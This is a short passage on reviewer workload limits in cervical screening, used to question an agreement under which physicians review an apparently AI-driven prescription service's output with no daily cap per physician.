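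Cervical screening has long limited how many cases each reviewer may examine. American rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides a day and require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the slides judged negative. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when staff using a computer-assisted system examined more than 100 a day. The right limit depends on the task, and one chosen for unaided work may be too high or too low once software has removed the easy cases. Doctronic's agreement fixes how many prescriptions physicians must review in total, but sets no limit on how many one physician may review in a day.
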